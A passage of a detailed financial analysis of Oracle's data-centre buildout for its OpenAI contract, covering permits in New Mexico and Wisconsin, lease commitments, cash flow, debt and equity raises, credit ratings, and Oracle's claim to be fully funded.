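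Oracle and its partner Yucca Growth Infrastructure responded to the department's questions with another redesign. Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%* says the redesign would lower permitted greenhouse gas emissions by more than 3 million tons a year. A 35% cut from the 10.1 million tons would leave roughly 6.6 million, still more than Albuquerque emits. A permit sets a maximum, so part of the cut may be emissions the plant would never have produced.

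Oracle has tried to win support in other ways. In September it invited proposals for 2 GW of solar, wind and geothermal projects in New Mexico, for delivery between 2027 and 2031. The campus would still run on gas, so these projects could offset its emissions but not eliminate them. They would also generate less than the campus uses, because solar and wind farms produce well under half of their rated output on average. Oracle also reports more than $994 million in contracts for New Mexico firms and more than 1,200 jobs for residents so far. It acknowledges in a press release footnote that its forecasts of further benefits assume the state approves the permit and the pipeline.

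On September 24, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a company from its obligations when events outside its control prevent it from meeting them. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, explains that Oracle wanted to be able to delay payments if the campus misses its 2028 target, not to leave the deal. Oracle said the same day that the project "remains on our planned schedule". That is consistent with the notice, which can protect a company against a delay that hasn't happened yet. Still, Oracle would have had little reason to send one if it thought a delay was unlikely.

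In mid-October, crews at the site were building the data center but had not started on its power plant, according to Gentin's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). At the end of the month, neither the Environment Department nor the hearing officer would rule on whether the permit's timetable was realistic. Searchlight New Mexico considered it unrealistic in *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026).

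### Port Washington, Wisconsin

Oracle is working with the developer Vantage on a campus of nearly 1 GW at Port Washington. The problem there is getting power from the grid, and American Transmission Co. has had to revise its application to build the connection.

The state's Public Service Commission also wants a guarantee, because a utility may have to build a power plant's worth of generation for a customer this large, and other households and businesses could have to pay for it if the customer leaves. In May 2026, the commission barred the utility from waiving the guarantee case by case and exempted only companies with a credit rating of at least A- or A3. Oracle doesn't qualify, and it said in a sworn statement that it might need a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay on its behalf, for more than $7 billion, at a cost of over $100 million a year. The commission declined to reopen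 the decision, according to Stan (2026) in *Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub*.

Other customers have no say in whether OpenAI succeeds, so the commission's rule is reasonable from their point of view. In October, Oracle promised to absorb $300 million in rising energy costs from Point Beach, a nuclear plant in the state. That would help with their bills but would not cover the cost of a power plant that Oracle no longer needed.

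### How much the delays matter

When an analyst asked about New Mexico and Wisconsin in September, Magouyrk said that neither site affects Oracle's revenue or earnings guidance for fiscal 2027. He added that large campuses open in phases and that Oracle is building in many other places, according to 龙. His answer has some support, since Oracle delivered its 850 MW that quarter without either site.

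But the answer covers only a short period, since fiscal 2027 ends in May 2027. Under the schedule reported in June, Wisconsin would not receive its first equipment until after that, and New Mexico would have had a few months of installation at most. Neither site could have added much to the year's revenue even if everything had gone well. According to Stock Alarm's transcript, Magouyrk also described the sites as about a gigawatt each, far below the 2.45 GW design for New Mexico.

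Oracle had given a similarly narrow answer before. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that labor and material shortages had pushed some of the data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. Oracle replied that there were no delays at sites "required to meet our contractual commitments", according to Stocktwits' *Oracle Denies Data Center Delay Report After Shares Slide*. That reply did not rule out a building opening later than planned if the contract allowed it. Oracle faces a harder test in 2028, when Epoch AI expects New Mexico alone to provide several times as much computing power as Abilene does now.

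## The OpenAI contract and how Oracle pays for the buildout

In July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle announced that they would develop 4.5 GW of Stargate capacity in addition to the Abilene site, but gave no price. That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. OpenAI soon put the partnership's value at more than $300 billion. Oracle has confirmed the 4.5 GW and speaks publicly of its contract with OpenAI, but it did not give the contract's value in its November 2026 statement about paying for the work.

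Spread evenly over five years, $300 billion is $60 billion a year. OCI's revenue of $7.4 billion in the latest quarter comes to just under $30 billion a year, so OpenAI alone would pay about twice as much as all of OCI's customers do now.

The payments will probably start well below $60 billion and rise as more buildings open. Oracle expects OCI revenue to rise steeply too. In October 2025, it forecast $34 billion in fiscal 2027, $77 billion in 2028, $129 billion in 2029 and $166 billion in 2030, according to Magouyrk's slides in Oracle's *Financial Analyst Meeting 2025* (2025). OCI met the plan's first target, $18 billion in fiscal 2026, but the hardest year is fiscal 2028, when revenue has to more than double.

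Oracle expects adjusted gross margins of 30% to 40% on AI infrastructure, according to *Oracle expects cloud sales of $166 billion by 2030 as business expands* (Nellis and Varghese, 2025). At those margins, $60 billion a year from OpenAI would leave $18 billion to $24 billion for interest, overheads, taxes and profit.

### How much revenue customers have promised

Oracle's backlog of contracted revenue, or RPO, was $138 billion at the end of May 2025. Three months later it was $455 billion, according to S&P Global's *Oracle bets big on cloud growth as AI demand accelerates* (2025). The OpenAI contract probably accounts for most of the $317 billion increase, since the contract's value is close to that amount.

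RPO has grown more slowly since then. It reached about $524 billion in November 2025, $553 billion in February 2026, $638 billion in May and $664 billion in August. The $209 billion increase in the headline of Oracle's latest results is for the whole year, and $26 billion of it came in the last quarter.

Oracle expects to earn only about 13% of the $664 billion, or roughly $86 billion, in the 12 months after August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). The other $578 billion or so depends on what Oracle can build and what its customers can pay in later years.

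OpenAI is by far the largest of those customers. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a long attack on Oracle's credit ratings, says about 45% of the $664 billion depends on OpenAI. That share comes to $299 billion, so nearly all of the contract has yet to be fulfilled. Oracle responds to worries about relying on one customer by pointing to its others. Magouyrk told analysts in October 2025 that new bookings were coming from a range of companies. Oracle had just signed $65 billion of infrastructure contracts in 30 days, and *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025) named Meta among the customers.

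### Who pays for what

Oracle did not have to pay up front for the buildings at Abilene. In October 2024, Crusoe formed a $3.4 billion joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure to fund the first two buildings. By May 2025, the partners had expanded the venture to $15 billion to cover all eight. JPMorgan provided most of the debt through two loans totaling $9.6 billion.

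Oracle pays rent to the venture, which uses it to repay the loans. Oracle also buys the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the finished campus will cost $31.2 billion, about twice the size of the venture, so the computers probably cost about as much as the rest of the campus. OpenAI pays Oracle once the computers work.

This puts Oracle between OpenAI and the lenders. Dubitsky says OpenAI is in effect renting Oracle's credit rating. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent, so banks can lend against the promise of an established company instead of a young one that spends more than it earns.

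Oracle's commitments for leases that had not yet started rose from $100 billion in August 2025 to $248 billion in November, according to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*. Oracle disclosed the November figure in its full quarterly filing, a day after an earnings release and analyst call that left it out (Bryant, 2025, *Oracle’s $248 Billion Rent is Next AI ‘Bombshell'*). By August 2026 the total was $288 billion, nearly all of it for data centers. None of this is on Oracle's balance sheet, because a lease goes there only when it begins.

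The leases also last much longer than the OpenAI contract. The leases Oracle had signed by November 2025 run for 15 to 19 years, according to the filing quoted in TechRadar's *Oracle reportedly signs major huge cloud data center deals*. If the $288 billion has similar terms, Oracle will eventually pay $15 billion to $19 billion a year in rent on it, and after five years it would still owe around $200 billion. Some of the leases serve other customers, but Oracle needs OpenAI to renew or another customer to take over the OpenAI campuses.

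Oracle acknowledges this in its June 2026 annual report, warning that its leases typically don't match its customer contracts in length or price, and that it could be stuck with data centers it doesn't need if a key customer can't pay. Companies list even unlikely risks in their annual reports, so the warning alone doesn't mean Oracle expects this to happen, but the mismatch it describes is in Oracle's actual contracts.

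Under some newer contracts, customers either pay Oracle in advance so that it can buy the GPUs, or buy the GPUs themselves and supply them to Oracle. By June 2026, these arrangements covered $75 billion of hardware, according to Oracle (2026). They reduce the amount Oracle has to borrow, and customers that supply their own chips also bear the risk that the chips become obsolete.

Oracle hasn't said how much of the $75 billion comes from OpenAI. It linked the arrangements mainly to contracts it added to RPO between December 2025 and May 2026, well after the OpenAI deal, so Oracle may still have to buy most of OpenAI's chips itself.

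### Spending ahead of revenue

Oracle has to pay for chips before it can charge for them, and it has repeatedly spent more than it planned. It raised its fiscal 2026 forecast of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) from $35 billion to $50 billion, then spent $55.7 billion. For fiscal 2027, Oracle expects capital expenditure of up to $95 billion, with customers covering up to $25 billion of that, according to The Standard's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates raising worries over growing debt*.

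The result is negative free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. Customer prepayments count as cash from operations, so they make the latest quarter look better than it would otherwise. The cash flow tables in Oracle's September results make it possible to separate them:

| | Fiscal 2026 | June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $32.0 billion | $23.1 billion |
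| Customer prepayments included in it | $4.6 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $55.7 billion | $28.5 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$23.7 billion | −$5.4 billion |
| Free cash flow without the prepayments | −$28.3 billion | −$16.8 billion |

The prepayments give Oracle cash without it having to sell bonds or shares. But Oracle has to provide computing in return, and it will collect less cash for that computing later. Oracle's accountants label the prepayments as having a "significant financing component", which means the customer pays so far ahead that it is in effect lending to Oracle.

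Oracle covered the rest of the gap with money from investors. In February 2026 it announced that it would raise up to $50 billion that year, and it says it raised $30 billion within days. Over fiscal 2026 it raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity. The equity appears to have been preferred stock, which pays 6.5% a year and later converts into ordinary shares. In the summer, Oracle raised another $20 billion by gradually selling ordinary shares on the open market.

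At the end of August, Oracle had $125.3 billion of debt and $37.1 billion in cash and securities. It paid $1.4 billion in interest that quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. Depreciation, the cost of equipment wearing out or becoming outdated, more than doubled to $3.2 billion.

### The cap on new fundraising

Oracle's shares fell about 60% between its 2025 investor day and the one on October 28, 2026, according to Cailian Press (2026), in *甲骨文，大涨10%*. Investors wanted to know when the spending would stop. Maxson told them that capital expenditure would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028. She expected free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Analysts had generally expected it to still be negative in fiscal 2029.

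Oracle also promised to raise no more than another $20 billion between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2030, half from shares and half from debt. The cap excludes refinancing of old debt and the $20 billion of shares that Oracle had already sold that summer. The stock rose as much as 14% during the day on the news (Dina, 2026, *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*) and closed up 10.7%.

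Oracle kept its fiscal 2030 revenue target at $225 billion (Oracle, 2026), the same as a year earlier, although RPO had grown by $209 billion since then. Some of the new contracts may bring in most of their revenue after 2030, or Oracle may have become more cautious about how quickly it can build.

The following Monday, Oracle used up the entire allowance. It priced 86.2 million shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the last closing price in its prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). It also sold five sets of notes:

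| Due | Amount | Annual interest |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2.00 billion | 7.000% |
| 2031 | $1.75 billion | 7.450% |
| 2033 | $2.25 billion | 7.850% |
| 2037 | $2.50 billion | 8.000% |
| 2046 | $1.50 billion | 8.650% |

These terms are expensive for a company with an investment-grade rating. Oracle will pay about $777 million a year in interest on the notes, an average rate of 7.8%, compared with an annualized rate of roughly 4.5% on its debt over the summer. The shares were costly too, since Oracle could have raised the same $10 billion by selling about 71 million shares at the $141 it got in the summer.

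The sale also contradicted what Oracle had told investors. In February it said it didn't expect to issue bonds in 2026 beyond that year's $50 billion program, and in June it said it didn't expect to issue any more debt in calendar 2026. It sold the notes five months later. The amount was no surprise, since Oracle had also said in June that it would raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, including the $20 billion of shares. It could have kept to its guidance on timing by waiting until January to sell the notes. Oracle may have wanted to take advantage of the better mood after the investor day, or to settle the funding question before conditions got worse. Investors have reason to treat its new cap as a plan that could change.

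### What worries investors

OpenAI's ability to pay is the biggest worry. It promised Oracle an average of $60 billion a year, about six times its annual revenue rate when it signed the contract, which was about $10 billion. It also has to pay other suppliers, including its new landlord in Ohio. Oracle can point to strong demand for computing and to OpenAI's quick use of Abilene, but neither guarantees that OpenAI will be able to pay.

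Credit rating agencies have become more cautious about Oracle. At the end of 2025, Fitch rated it BBB with a stable outlook, while Moody's and S&P had negative outlooks, according to CreditSights. In July 2026, S&P cut its rating to BBB-, one step above speculative grade, or "junk". Another cut would make Oracle's bonds junk, which some investors can't hold. Oracle's rating has already caused trouble in Wisconsin, where the company may need a letter of credit for more than $7 billion.

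Investors appear more worried than the agencies. On October 19, the quoted price of insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years reached 2.95% of the insured amount per year, according to EconoTimes. Dubitsky puts the price a year earlier at under 0.6%. If lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, as traders usually assume, the October price implies a roughly one-in-five chance of default within five years. The true odds are probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking on risk.

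Dubitsky also cites reports that an $18 billion loan for the New Mexico campus traded at 90 cents on the dollar. The campus still lacked a gas pipeline and an air permit in October.

He thinks Oracle's rating should be six steps lower, largely because he estimates that its obligations are 9.3 times its annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA), when an investment-grade company should be near 3. His estimate appears to include Oracle's future leases. Based on its latest quarter, Oracle's adjusted operating income plus depreciation is about $45 billion a year. Its debt after the November sale, about $135 billion, is 3 times that. Adding the $288 billion of future leases brings the ratio to 9.4.

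Dubitsky is right that the leases are binding and that a ratio without them understates Oracle's obligations. But his ratio includes as much as 19 years of rent on buildings that haven't opened, and none of the revenue they will bring in. It is a good estimate of Oracle's position if OpenAI fails and nobody replaces it. If OpenAI pays, Oracle's earnings should grow along with its rent. Maxson has promised that net debt will be less than 3.5 times adjusted EBITDA by fiscal 2029. But net debt normally leaves out most lease commitments, so Oracle could meet that target and still owe far more in rent than it does now.

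Oracle's chips could also lose value quickly. Nvidia's newer generations do more work for the same electricity, and Oracle is about to install Vera Rubin chips while it is still filling Abilene with Blackwells. Oracle says that 97.9% of its GPUs are in use and that customers renew at a 20% premium. This is good evidence that older chips don't lose value quickly during a shortage, but weaker evidence about the early 2030s, when OpenAI's contract will be ending and many other data centers will have opened. Until then, the long contract gives Oracle some protection, provided that OpenAI keeps paying for chips it no longer considers the best.

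### The claim to be "fully funded"

On Friday, November 20, 2026, Oracle announced on X that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI." It also said it was the first hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, to be fully funded for the current round of investment. Oracle posted the announcement at 4:01 p.m. New York time, one minute after the stock market closed, according to Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*. The shares rose as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading.

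Oracle added that any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong", but didn't name any. It mentioned private talks with vendors, which it called "additional options" that the OpenAI contract didn't depend on. Oracle said the vendor financing it needed was already in place.

Vendor financing is credit or deferred payment that a supplier arranges so that a customer can buy its equipment. For Oracle, it would mean installing chips now and paying for them later, ideally after OpenAI has started to pay. Oracle's statement didn't name the vendors or give the amount or terms, so this is the hardest part of its funding to judge. Its accounts up to August show little sign of vendor financing. Some of it would probably appear under short-term financing tied to capital expenditure. That line brought in a net $3.3 billion in fiscal 2026, but in the following quarter Oracle paid back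 $0.8 billion more than it received. If vendor financing is to play a large part, most of it must date from after August.

Rough arithmetic suggests that Oracle's claim is plausible but leaves little margin. Its cash and securities at the end of August, plus the proceeds of the November sale, total about $57 billion. If Oracle spends what it has forecast for fiscal 2027 and continues at the same pace until December 2027, when the second half of fiscal 2028 begins, it would still have to pay about $110 billion in capital expenditure and $8 billion in dividends. Even if it used all of that $57 billion and refinanced all maturing debt, it would need about $61 billion from operations, customers and vendors over those five quarters, or about $12 billion a quarter.

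Oracle's operations brought in $11.7 billion last quarter, excluding the prepayments, so it is already close to that level. Growing revenue should help, as should customer contributions of up to $25 billion due this fiscal year. But Oracle has exceeded its spending forecasts before, and it has promised not to ask investors for more money. If costs rise again or OpenAI pays late, Oracle will have to rely more on its vendors, slow construction or break that promise.

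In the same statement, Oracle repeated its targets of positive cash flow in the second half of fiscal 2028 and more than $30 billion in fiscal 2029, which starts in June 2028. It also repeated its target for growth to pay for itself from fiscal 2029 on. Oracle's 2025 plan calls for OCI to bring in $129 billion that year, more than four times its current rate, with OpenAI supplying a large part of it.
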